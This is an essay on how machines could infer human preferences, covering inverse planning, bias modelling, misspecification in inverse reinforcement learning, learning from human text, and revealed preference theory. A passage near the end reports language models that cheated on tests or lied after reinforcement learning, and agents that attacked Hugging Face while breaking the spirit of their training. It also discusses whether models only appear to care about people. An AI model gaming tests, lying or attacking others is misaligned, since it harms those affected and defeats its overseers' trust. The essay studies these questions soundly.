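*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example. A hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building blocks his view of the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

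Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be there. A rule such as "people want what they walk towards" could not produce this answer, because the Mexican truck is not in the scene.

Baker and colleagues model the student as a planner who cannot see the whole situation and so acts on probabilities about it. (The technical name is a partially observable Markov decision process.) For a single action, the observer's inference is

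Pr(b₀, b₁, d, o, s | a) ∝ Pr(a | b₁, d) × Pr(b₁ | o, b₀) × Pr(o | s) × Pr(b₀, d, s)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor after it is the probability that the student takes action a if he has beliefs b₁ and desires d. This factor uses the Boltzmann formula, with a small penalty for every step he walks. The second is the probability that seeing o changes his initial beliefs b₀ to b₁. The third is the probability that he sees o in the real situation s, which depends on his line of sight. The last is the observer's prior for b₀, d and s.

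An example with invented numbers shows how the parts interact. Suppose that the student expects either the Lebanese or the Mexican truck behind the building, and that all six combinations of favourite and expectation are equally likely at first.

| Favourite | Expects | Probability of going to look | Probability of turning back on seeing the Lebanese truck | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Lebanese | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
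| Korean | Mexican | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.0450 |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0100 |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.1000 |
| Mexican | Mexican | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.4500 |

His going to look lets the observer practically rule out Korean as his favourite and leaves the other two at 48% each. When he turns back, the probability that Mexican is his favourite rises to 79%, and the probability that he had expected the Mexican truck rises from 50% to 72.5%. His earlier expectation has no effect on whether he turns back, since by then he has seen what is there. But turning back is evidence that he wanted Mexican food, and someone who wanted it would probably not have made the detour unless he expected to find it.

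### The food-truck experiment

To test whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants animations of the student as a triangle moving around a grid. The 78 scenarios varied the trucks present, the layout of the buildings, and the student's starting point and path. Participants rated how much he liked each truck and what he had believed about the far spot before setting out. The researchers compared the average ratings with the model's predictions for the 73 scenarios in which the student's path made sense for a rational planner.

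They also tested three simpler models. One assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, and another assumed that walking took him no effort. The third left out mental states and predicted the ratings from how he moved relative to the trucks. The models' predictions correlated with people's ratings as follows, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 |
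| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The movement cues did as well as the full model on beliefs, but they used ten weights fitted to the participants' own ratings. A second experiment showed a clearer difference. Participants knew the student's order of preference among three food carts and had to work out from his search where the carts were. The researchers had not designed the model for this task, yet its predictions correlated at 0.91 with people's answers over 19 scenarios. Movement cues reached only 0.61, even with 48 fitted weights.

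This is good evidence that people reason jointly about beliefs and desires, at least when they watch someone look for lunch. But some of the model's fit is coarse. The scenarios fall into seven broad types, and once the researchers controlled for type, the model did not detectably predict the remaining differences in desire ratings. Baker and colleagues also limit their claim to what they call core mentalizing, which covers how people understand others who move and reach for things in plain view, and leave aside the explicit, verbal reasoning about minds that children master later.

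The experiment shows that the model's judgements match the participants', but it cannot show whether the participants were right, because the triangle has no real favourite truck. A machine that shared people's assumptions would be easier to correct and to talk to, but it would also share any mistakes people make in interpreting one another's behaviour.

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), an earlier report of the food-truck task, kept in its overall comparison the five scenarios that the 2017 analysis left out. In these, the student takes the longer route to check the far spot, which no combination of beliefs and desires in the model can justify. They account for most of the largest gaps between the model's predictions and people's ratings. So the model did worst where the student seemed to have made a mistake, which is also where Armstrong and Mindermann's problem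 is hardest.

Other researchers have since extended the approach. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) reproduces the food-truck inferences with a newer model. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used inverse planning to predict how people judge sentences about what someone believes. Their model matched people's judgements much better than models that left out mental states did.

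### Building errors into the planner

One way to deal with mistakes is to model them in the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and temptation. It considers people like the smoker who wishes she could quit, because random noise is a poor model of such persistent lapses.

They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. The constant k sets how strongly the person discounts. With k at 1, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days ($3.23). She therefore plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind on day 30.

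Her route depends on whether she foresees the temptation. Suppose she prefers a vegetarian café to a donut shop, and the shortest way to the café passes the donut shop. A "naive" planner takes the short route, expecting to walk past the shop, but gives in when she reaches it. A "sophisticated" planner knows that she would give in and takes a longer route to avoid it. The naive planner's path looks odd to an observer who knows nothing about temptation. She could have bought a donut at an identical shop closer to where she started, and someone who wanted the café would have kept walking.

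Evans and colleagues infer all of this at once. Given a path, their program computes probabilities for the person's beliefs, how much she values each restaurant, whether she is naive, sophisticated or not subject to temptation, how strongly she discounts, and how noisy her choices are. From the naive path it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut shop, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donut shop.

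They then compared the program's inferences with people's in three experiments. In the first, 120 participants who had already seen the person choose the café twice rated temptation the best explanation for both the naive and the sophisticated path. In the second, 71 participants wrote their own explanations without knowing what the person believed or had done before. Many suggested that she had false beliefs, for instance that she didn't know about the nearer donut shop. The program and the participants agreed on which three kinds of explanation were most plausible.

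The third experiment had the most bearing on preference learning. Fifty people saw someone go to the donut shop twice and the café once, and said which she preferred. A learner that only counted visits would conclude that she preferred the donut shop. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of the participants chose it.

The first figure is one program's confidence, and the second is the share of people who gave a particular answer, about 27 out of 50. That is barely more than half, so the result does not show that people reliably recognise the influence of temptation, but it does show that many of them do not infer a preference from frequency alone. The program could reach the same conclusion only because its designers had thought of temptation beforehand.

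### Learning the errors from data

Nobody has a complete list of human errors, so a natural next step is to have the machine learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this in simulation. They asked how few assumptions would be enough to get round Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

The simulated people moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others were naive or sophisticated about temptation, looked only a few steps ahead, or over- or underestimated the risk of slipping onto the wrong square. Each type also had a noisier version. A neural network modelled the planner, taking a map and a reward function and returning behaviour. The learner had to infer both the network's settings and the rewards from 8,000 examples of behaviour on different maps.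 The measure of success was how much of the available reward an agent would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred rewards.

The researchers assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way on similar maps, and then tried two further assumptions. One learner was given the real rewards on 7,000 of the maps, learned the planner from these, and applied it to the rest. The other was given no rewards but started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, which amounts to assuming that people are close to rational. Averaged over all the simulated people, the first learner achieved about 90% of the maximum reward and the second 85 or 86%, depending on how it was trained. A network built on the assumption that everyone plans perfectly achieved 67%, and one built on the assumption that everyone follows the Boltzmann formula achieved about 80%.

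Without the head start towards rationality, the second learner failed. Its inferred rewards were worth 3% of the maximum in one version and a negative amount in the other. The first version was still the best of all the learners at predicting moves on maps with rearranged walls. It predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves correctly, compared with at most 64% for the learners that had recovered useful rewards. This trained network is an example of what Armstrong and Mindermann had shown, that a model can predict behaviour well without containing a good account of wants.

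When the demonstrator planned perfectly, an exact planning program recovered rewards worth 98% of the maximum, while both learned planners reached only 86 or 87%, because a neural network plans imprecisely. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach needed better networks, and that for the foreseeable future designers should combine learning with what is already known about human biases. They did not test real people, whose biases probably vary from one kind of task to another.

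Research on predicting human choices supports a similar conclusion. The review *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes a series of contests to predict how people choose between gambles. When the training data covered 90 pairs of gambles, theories from psychologists and economists generally beat standard machine learning. With 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning beat the theories. With about 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing theory, but a mixture of the classic theories did equally well with far less data. These contests measured only prediction, not how well a model separates a person's tastes from her mistakes.

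### Inferring wants from other wants

Even with a perfect model of how someone plans, a machine could observe only a small part of what they care about. Few people, for example, have ever done anything that shows whether they want a scorpion in their bedroom. De Font-Reaulx is still confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want one there. He thinks he can tell because people want most things for the sake of other things, and a scorpion threatens the cousin's health, which the cousin surely values. A learner with a model of rational planning could therefore infer some wants from others, as well as from actions.

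His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. He measures how much an outcome o matters to her through some other outcome x by comparing her prospects with and without o:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)]

V is how much she values an outcome, P is how likely she thinks it is, and ¬ means "not". The total value of o adds these impacts to whatever she values in o for its own sake, written r(o):

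V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Suppose Miriam values catching flu at −100, staying well at 0 and a sore arm from the vaccine at −1. She thinks her risk of flu is 10% without the vaccine and 4% with it. Her prospects are then 0.04 × (−100) = −4 if she gets vaccinated and 0.10 × (−100) = −10 if she does not. The impact of vaccination is −4 − (−10) = 6, so getting vaccinated is worth 6 − 1 = 5 to her. If she were already immune, the impact would be 0, leaving only the sore arm, and she would have no reason to get vaccinated.

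A machine could also run the calculation backwards. Given Miriam's beliefs about the risks and her choice to get the vaccine, it can infer that 0.06 times the badness of flu outweighs a sore arm, so flu is at least 17 times as bad. It can then predict that she would welcome a new pill that gave the same protection without the sore arm, although it has never observed her choosing one. A standard learner might simply attach a reward to being vaccinated. It then couldn't predict her response to the pill, and might offer her a second dose she has no use for.

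De Font-Reaulx adds a refinement for cases where o and x go together without one causing the other. Cautious people may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to wash their hands. The probability of flu among vaccinated people would then overstate the vaccine's effect, because it would also reflect the hand-washing. He therefore replaces the ordinary probability with the probability of x if someone *brought about* o and changed nothing else.

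De Font-Reaulx offers this as a theoretical proposal and reports no experiment. It would let a machine infer much more from limited evidence, but the machine's mistakes would also spread to its other conclusions. Miriam may be getting vaccinated because her employer insists, or to protect her grandmother, and a machine that missed this would base further conclusions on a fear of flu that she doesn't have. The figure of 17 also depends on her beliefs. If she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk by only one percentage point, flu must be at least 100 times as bad as a sore arm. He leaves open what a machine should do when a want rests on a false belief, as when someone smokes only because she thinks it is harmless.

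### When the planner is slightly wrong

All these inferences assume that the model of planning is at least approximately right. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A learner that knows people underestimate how long work takes will infer that the student wanted to finish on time. A learner that can explain errors only by temptation may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and might then delete the paper so that the student could write it again.

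How accurate a learner's model of behaviour must be is partly a mathematical question. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred rewards become faulty. They covered perfect planning, the Boltzmann formula and the closely related causal entropy maximisation. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured this sensitivity and found that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

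Suppose Ben has a severe nut allergy, and avoiding a dish with nuts is worth 20 units to him. The Boltzmann formula with β = 1 predicts that he would choose the nut dish about twice in a billion meals. In fact he picks up the wrong plate 1% of the time because he is distracted. The model is wrong about his behaviour by only one percentage point, but a learner that uses the formula will infer from the 1% that the difference in value is about 4.6 units, less than a quarter of what it really is. If a restaurant is one unit better than its rival but carries a 10% risk of nuts in the food, the learner will send him there, because it calculates the expected loss from the nuts as 0.46 units when it is really 2.

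In simulations by Shah and colleagues, when the network assumed perfect planning but the person was noisily rational, the rewards it inferred were worth only about 9% of the maximum. When it assumed noise but the person planned perfectly, they were worth 74%. It seems safer to assume too many errors than too few, which fits the finding that overestimating β does particular damage.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) frames the practical question as how much of the error researchers must remove, by hand or by learning, before the inferences become accurate. The answer depends on the kind of error, so no single figure could settle it.

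*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee for one kind of mistake, where a person's behaviour fits the assumed planner perfectly, but for a reward function slightly different from her real one. She may be a little mistaken about the aim of the task, or more or less random than the learner expects. In new environments, the learned reward then does as well as the person herself would, apart from the usual error of learning from limited data. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate, since it assumes that a *nearby* reward function explains the mistakes. The reward function that explains Ben's wrong plates is far from the real one. Even where the guarantee holds, the learner only does as well as the person it observes, and has not learned to correct her mistakes.

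### People with limited time to think

The most developed proposal for a better planner comes from critics of the standard one, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024). Their *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects to both remedies above. Listing the known biases, as Evans and colleagues do, will lead to wrong inferences wherever the list is incomplete. Learning the biases, as Shah and colleagues do, requires some constraint on what counts as an error, or the absurd explanations will return.

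Ho and Griffiths suggest resource rationality as the constraint. On this approach, people make good use of limited time, attention and computing power, and many apparent biases result from economising on these. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. People overestimate the chance of dramatic events because they judge from a few remembered cases, and dramatic cases are worth remembering. Ho and Griffiths find the approach appealing because it combines generality with accuracy. Classical rationality applies to every situation but makes false predictions, while the long list of biases is accurate in particular situations but gives little guidance in new ones.

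Suppose Ben has for years paid £2 a month more than he needs to for his phone contract. A learner that expects noisy but otherwise rational choices will conclude from his consistency that he likes his provider. But comparing contracts would take him an evening, which he values at £30, and would save only £24 a year. A learner that allows for the time comparing takes can infer almost nothing from his staying about which provider he likes. If he knew he could save £10 a month, staying would be much stronger evidence that he likes his provider. For the same reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought.

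They also think this assumption may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which a preference for simple explanations can't do. A person who carefully worked out the best option and then did the opposite would be wasting her effort, so a resource-rational model excludes her. But excluding her is itself a normative assumption, though a plausible one.

The harder problem is estimating how much effort a decision takes. An observer who is free to choose this figure can excuse almost any choice, and Ben's evening might be worth £30 or £300. Researchers need to measure the effort independently, for instance from how long people take over decisions where their preferences are clear. Limited thinking also may not explain temptation, since a smoker who lights up while wishing she wouldn't has probably thought about it a great deal.

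Even a perfect account of human error would not satisfy Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who doubt that people's wants fit on the single scale that all these planners use. A reward function that scores one moment at a time cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise, because keeping it depends on what happened earlier. Some choices also involve values that people cannot weigh against each other. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where she is likely to be poor and moving to a rich country without political freedom. She may prefer neither option, yet not regard them as equally good. An inverse planner that sees her move will still assign a number to each country, and so will de Font-Reaulx's formula, which adds up impacts of every kind.

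In their alternative, a person first evaluates her options by separate standards, such as freedom and security, then weighs the standards against each other as far as she can, and finally decides. A machine that modelled these stages could tell a firm preference from a decision she made because she had to do something. They also argue that an AI system should answer to standards appropriate to its role and agreed by the people it affects, rather than to anybody's preferences as such. If so, correctly inferring what people want would be only part of what an assistant has to do.

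## The view that general learning from human data will supply it

Inverse planning still needs engineers to build a planner, but a third group thinks nobody needs to write down any part of a theory of mind. People constantly explain why they and others do things, in novels, court reports, letters and gossip, and a machine that learns to predict enough of this writing may learn to attribute beliefs and desires. Learning preferences would then still require the machine to have a theory of mind, but engineers would not have to build it in.

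### The cat objection

A commenter argued for this view under *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, Armstrong's summary of his case for deliberately implanting a theory of mind. The commenter called the argument from instinct the weakest part and compared understanding minds to recognising cats. People also recognise cats by instinct and can't say how they do it, yet the methods that work best on cat pictures work well on many other things, and programs designed specially for cats tend to do worse.

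Armstrong answered that he was willing to believe such methods might work for theory of mind too, if they learned from that kind of data, but that this would not solve the problem of underdefined preferences. He no longer insisted that deliberate construction was the only way, though more data might still not solve that problem.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) had already compared learning values to learning to recognise cats. Soares, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of very capable AI, pointed out that writing a rule by hand for spotting a cat in a video is difficult if not impossible, but engineers can train a program to do it. He suggested approaching human values in a similarly indirect way. He noted, however, that a program that learns values has to sort outcomes rather than images, and that it was unclear what a data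 set of outcomes would look like. Supporters of the third view can answer that ordinary prose can serve as that data set.

### Sentences as labels

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns behaviour without labels. Armstrong's remedy is to add labels such as "this person is happy" or "she failed to get what she wanted", and human writing contains many of them. "She left because she was hurt" gives an action and its motive. Many common verbs, such as "forgot", "gave in", "meant to" and "pretended", also separate what a person wants from how well she pursues it, a distinction that behaviour alone cannot settle. Writers use these verbs without needing a theory of bias.

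Such words help to interpret Ben's Saturday cake. "Ben treated himself to a cake" suggests that he enjoys a weekly treat, and "Ben gave in and bought a cake" suggests that he is trying to stop. "Ben walked past the bakery, lost in thought" describes the absent-minded cake-lover. Hardly anyone writes that Ben always does the opposite of what he wants. A learner that knows how people write about bakeries therefore starts with some idea of which readings are likely, although all four fit his behaviour equally well.

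Consider a short passage from an imaginary novel:

> Nora laughed at Daniel's joke, said she had an early start and went home before pudding. She had no early start. The joke had hurt her, and she hoped he would ring.

A learner shown only the guests' movements sees Nora walk to the door before the others. With enough dinners to study, it might learn to predict when guests leave. But it could still take her leaving as a sign that she prefers being at home, and a machine that acted on this might offer to book her an earlier taxi next time.

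The learner with the text gets much more. It learns a motive for her leaving, and that a laugh need not express amusement and people give false reasons to be polite. It also learns of something Nora wants but does nothing in the scene to get, since only Daniel can make the call. A machine that understood this might suggest that he ring her.

A learner can get little from a single passage, but it can estimate probabilities from thousands of similar ones. Suppose its texts contain 1,000 scenes in which a guest leaves early after a joke that mocks her, and the writers attribute her leaving to hurt in 700 of them, to tiredness in 200 and to something else in 100. When the learner reads a new scene of this kind without an explanation, it will give hurt a probability of about 70%. The learner that has only movements cannot estimate this probability, however many dinners it observes.

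The 70% measures how often writers give hurt as the reason, which may differ from how often guests are hurt. Novelists cannot be wrong about characters they invent, but real people may not resemble those characters, and witnesses, biographers and gossips make mistakes. Treating the two figures as the same is itself a normative assumption that people are mostly right about why others act. The theorem does not rule out a learner that rejects this assumption and supposes, for example, that writers always state the opposite of what they think.

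So the third view is compatible with the theorem because it still makes an assumption about minds. It replaces thousands of particular assumptions about jokes and cakes with one broad assumption about writers. Developers adopt this assumption, without having to state it, when they ask a trained model why Nora left and rely on the answer. This resembles Armstrong's optimistic scenario, in which a few labels let a machine learn the rest by reading, except that the labels are already in the text.

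### Where the labels run out

People who label examples can easily leave out something important. Soares retells a parable about a program trained to tell photographs of empty woods from photographs of woods with a hidden tank. Someone had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one, so the program learned to detect brightness. Soares feared a similar mistake about values. People might give a learner examples of happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones, but not think to include a mechanical doll with a low rating. The learner might then conclude that human-shaped things that proclaim their happiness are valuable, and build dolls that do this.

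Soares wanted the learner to notice such gaps and ask about them, but it would need some sense of which gaps matter. He imagined a learner that spends one week asking its programmers about wind patterns and another week asking about elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. He observed that a system with a refined enough model of people might already be able to infer that they care more about brains than about wind. Learning from text could provide such a model, since stories about automata and false smiles cover cases that a team of labellers would miss.

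Armstrong's reservation applies where people have no settled preference to describe, for instance because advanced AI has created a situation that no writer has considered. Soares gives an example of how labels can fail when a system's model of the world changes. Programmers teach a system to make diamond by labelling outcomes according to how many carbon atoms are bonded to four others. The system then adopts a physics of protons, neutrons and electrons, finds no "atoms" in its new model, and may become indifferent between nearly all outcomes. The wish to survive could fail in a similar way. Everyone understands it until a machine can copy a person and destroy the original, and then people disagree about whether she has survived. A model trained on text will still give an answer, but the answer may not reflect anything she wants.

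Another commenter on Armstrong's summary suggested inferring a person's preferences under several theories of mind and keeping the preferences that all the theories imply. Text suits this proposal because its many writers interpret people in different ways. However, the method would identify the fewest preferences where the writers disagree most, and the copying machine is probably such a case.

### Barnett's argument

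The third view became much more popular with the arrival of capable language models, which are trained to predict the next word in vast amounts of human text. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 description of the older difficulty. A programmer who wanted an AI to promote happiness would have to define "happiness" in a programming language, ultimately in terms of mathematical operators and memory addresses. Nobody knew how to do this. A language model instead learns the word from how people use it, before anyone trains the model to follow instructions.

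Matthew Barnett drew out the consequences in 2023, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He took his examples from MIRI. In a story by the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a man wants his mother out of a burning building but asks a genie only to move her further from its centre, so the genie throws her out. Soares used the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which fills Mickey Mouse's cauldron and then floods the room. Barnett took these stories to illustrate what MIRI called value identification, the problem of specifying a function that measures how good any outcome is and that a machine could safely pursue.

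He argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of that year, was well on the way to solving this problem about as well as an ordinary person could. It gave reasonable answers to moral questions and generally did what users meant, even when they worded their requests loosely. People could also ask it for its judgements and get them, whereas a machine that privately understood human values might lie about them or keep silent. He said explicitly that he was not claiming GPT-4 cared about those values. A year later, Barnett restated his main point more simply, saying that many writers on AI safety around 2015 had expected a general AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal with rigid literalness, and that language models typically do not behave like that.

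By 2026 some researchers had gone further. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough, told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that models trained on human text now understand human values "fairly innately". *Alignment is proven tractable* gives a good example of such understanding. A child asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to, and the model tells the child to ask their parents. To give this answer for the right reason, a model has to recognise that the child holds a false belief and that the parents encouraged it out of kindness. The essay still claims only that the problem has become tractable, and it grants that users can easily trick models into ignoring their values.

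### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that the hard part is shaping what a superintelligence itself prefers, and that he had never thought it would be hard for one to predict what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of human wishes matters because developers have to get all that detail into the machine's preferences, which is harder and more dangerous than getting in a single fact. Soares had made the same distinction in 2015 with a comparison to evolution. People now know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they don't conclude that contraceptives are wrong.

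Another participant summed up Barnett's side as saying that one line of code can now supply the detail by asking GPT what is good. A critic answered that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up, and nobody thinks this would solve much of the alignment problem. Barnett's defenders pointed out that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing of the situation, while engineers can build a language model into the system that makes the decisions. Whichever side is right about alignment, the critic concedes what matters for preference learning by comparing GPT to a random person, who has a human theory of mind.

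Some of Barnett's readers asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without sharing them. Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes this hard to answer, since it applies to a machine's behaviour as well as to Ben's. A model that cares about people could give considerate answers, but so could one that wants only to give answers people approve of. Inspecting the model's internal workings would not settle the question without some idea of what caring looks like there.

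The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that a machine can know what "honesty" means without being moved by it. But it argues that a model with such concepts early in its development is more likely to end up with motives built from them. Natural selection, by contrast, could not point human motives directly at spreading one's genes. Yudkowsky and Soares are unconvinced. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI could act nicely 95% of the time today for many reasons that would not lead to a good outcome for humanity.

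People who build the models take both sides of this seriously. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic writes that the problem looks increasingly solvable, but he lists several earlier models that cheated on tests or lied after heavy reinforcement learning. He told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because the models were not yet really superhuman. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is more worried. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he reports that developers do use what models have learned from human text to align them, but that this becomes unreliable under further training. A model that has to achieve very hard objectives can learn to adapt its decent-sounding reasoning to serve them. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, they kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the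 spirit of what they had been taught.

Whether preference learning requires a theory of mind is a question about what the learner must know. A swindler who understands exactly what his victim wants has an excellent theory of mind but no concern for her, and a machine could be like him. So MIRI's reply does not refute the third view, and a machine's bad conduct is weak evidence against it.

The two questions meet when engineers use a machine's estimate of what people want as its goal. A small error may then become serious, because the machine will look for outcomes that score well, including strange ones where the estimate is poor. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that has learned every human value except the love of novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. They think this failure is unlikely, but it shows why an estimate good enough for conversation might not be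 good enough as a goal. Barnett thinks matching an ordinary person's judgement is enough, and by that standard the strange cases matter less.

### What the view predicts

If general learning supplies the capacity, models should get better at attributing motives as they learn from more human data, without anyone adding a planner or a list of biases. Built-in theories might still help where data are scarce, as they did in the contests to predict people's choices between gambles, but their advantage should shrink as the data grow.

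The ability should also persist when a story changes slightly. Suppose an editor removes the sentence explaining Nora's motive and puts her in the kitchen, out of earshot, when Daniel makes his joke. A learner that understands that she had to hear the joke to be hurt by it will look for another reason why she left, whereas one that has only learned to associate jokes and early departures with hurt will still say she left because she was hurt. If models succeeded on familiar stories but failed on altered ones, that would be strong evidence against the view, at least for those models.

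If this view is right, models should do worst where people have written least. They should be worse at interpreting silent film of a stranger crossing a car park than a written story about him, and worse at understanding people whom few others have written about. Training on more data of the missing kind should reduce these weaknesses. If it didn't, Armstrong's case for deliberate construction would look stronger.

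A model that learns from human attributions should also make human mistakes, such as reading a motive into an accident when most writers would. Errors that few people would make count more against the view, even if the model scores well on average, because they suggest that it has learned some other way of predicting the same sentences.

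## The view that choices can be used without attributing mental states

The three views so far disagree about where a machine would get a theory of mind, but all assume that it needs one. Some economists and machine-learning researchers doubt this. We can observe people's choices but not their beliefs or desires, and a learner might do well enough by finding the pattern in those choices and extending it to new ones.

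### Samuelson's programme

Economists were the first to try using choices without attributing mental states. In the 1930s they explained demand by assuming that shoppers buy the goods they prefer, but many thought nobody could measure the satisfaction, or utility, behind a purchase. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to remove "the last vestiges of utility analysis" from economics by deriving the theory of demand from restrictions on choices alone. Beck (2024) traces the project's later history in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*.

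Samuelson's main restriction is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she must not buy the other when she could have afforded the first. Suppose Ben spends £6 a week on fruit. In the first week apples cost £1 and pears £2, and he buys three pears, although three apples would have cost only £3. In the second week the prices are reversed, and he buys three apples, although three pears would have cost only £3. If he always prefers more fruit to less, no ranking of bundles makes both purchases the best he could afford.

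Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger restriction, which also rules out longer cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), yields everything the older theory had implied about demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now fit such functions to observed choices and use them to predict choices from other sets of options.

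This is very close to inverse reinforcement learning, except that an economist who takes the strict view does not claim that the function describes anything in the shopper's mind. On that view, "Ben prefers pears to apples" means only that he would choose pears when both were available. In the everyday sense of "prefer", he could prefer pears and still take apples by mistake.

In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", the economist Amartya Sen objected that economists expect too much of this one ranking. In a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, he says it is supposed to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done, and describe what she actually does. The axioms guarantee only the last, since a smoker may buy cigarettes consistently while wishing she did not want them.

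### A spoonful of wasabi

Another objection, which Ben's anchovies illustrated, is that a choice depends on beliefs as well as wants. Beck discusses an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado cream.

Suppose this happens on Monday and that Sam could have eaten nothing instead. Someone who records only choices will write down that she prefers a spoonful of wasabi to nothing, and a helpful machine with this record will serve her another on Tuesday. She now knows what it is and refuses. According to the record, she prefers wasabi to nothing and also nothing to wasabi, which violates the weak axiom, as Ben's fruit choices did.

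There are three ways to deal with the apparent inconsistency in Sam's choices. One could accept that she is inconsistent, but then the theory predicts nothing about her. One could say that her tastes changed overnight, but then the machine may reasonably offer her wasabi again on Wednesday. Or one could describe Monday's option as "what Sam took to be avocado cream". This makes her choices consistent and correctly predicts that she will accept avocado cream and refuse wasabi, but it relies on a fact about what she believed.

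In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) concluded that economists should abandon revealed preference. He thought its defenders were right to want testable theories but wrong to ban any mention of subjective states. The problem is especially clear in game theory, where what a player does depends on what she expects the others to do. If Ben walks to the north entrance of a station because he thinks his friend is waiting there, we can't tell from his choice whether he likes that entrance.

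Sen (1993) went further in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, arguing that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Suppose Ben takes a biscuit when there are two on the plate but declines when there is only one. His choices are inconsistent if the options are described only as "biscuit" and "no biscuit", but consistent if he declines because he thinks it impolite to take the last one.

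### Thoma's defence

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that beliefs matter, but only for describing a person's options. Once economists have described the options in a way that fits what she believes about them, a preference can still be nothing more than a pattern of choice. According to Beck, Thoma proposes two conditions for a good description. It must be consistent with the person's beliefs about her options, and it must include any feature that would change her choice if she believed it to be present rather than absent. The wasabi example falls under the first condition and the last biscuit under the second.

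Thoma leaves motives out because they vary so much. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), she points out that people act from habit, impulse, obligation or careful calculation, and that psychologists dispute how each of these works. A theory that describes only consistent choice applies to all of these cases, and also to the rats and pigeons whose choices economists have studied.

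Thoma also doubts that people have preferences as detailed as the theory requires. Someone might drink coffee on an ordinary day because they like the taste, but tea before an important meeting because coffee makes them nervous. To represent these choices consistently, an economist has to rank options such as "coffee on a day without a meeting". Hardly anyone forms an attitude towards that option before choosing a drink. The person has two simple desires, for the taste of coffee and for steady nerves, and Thoma thinks we can infer such desires from the pattern of choices. She has no objection to attributing desires to people, but denies that the economist's ranking is a list of them.

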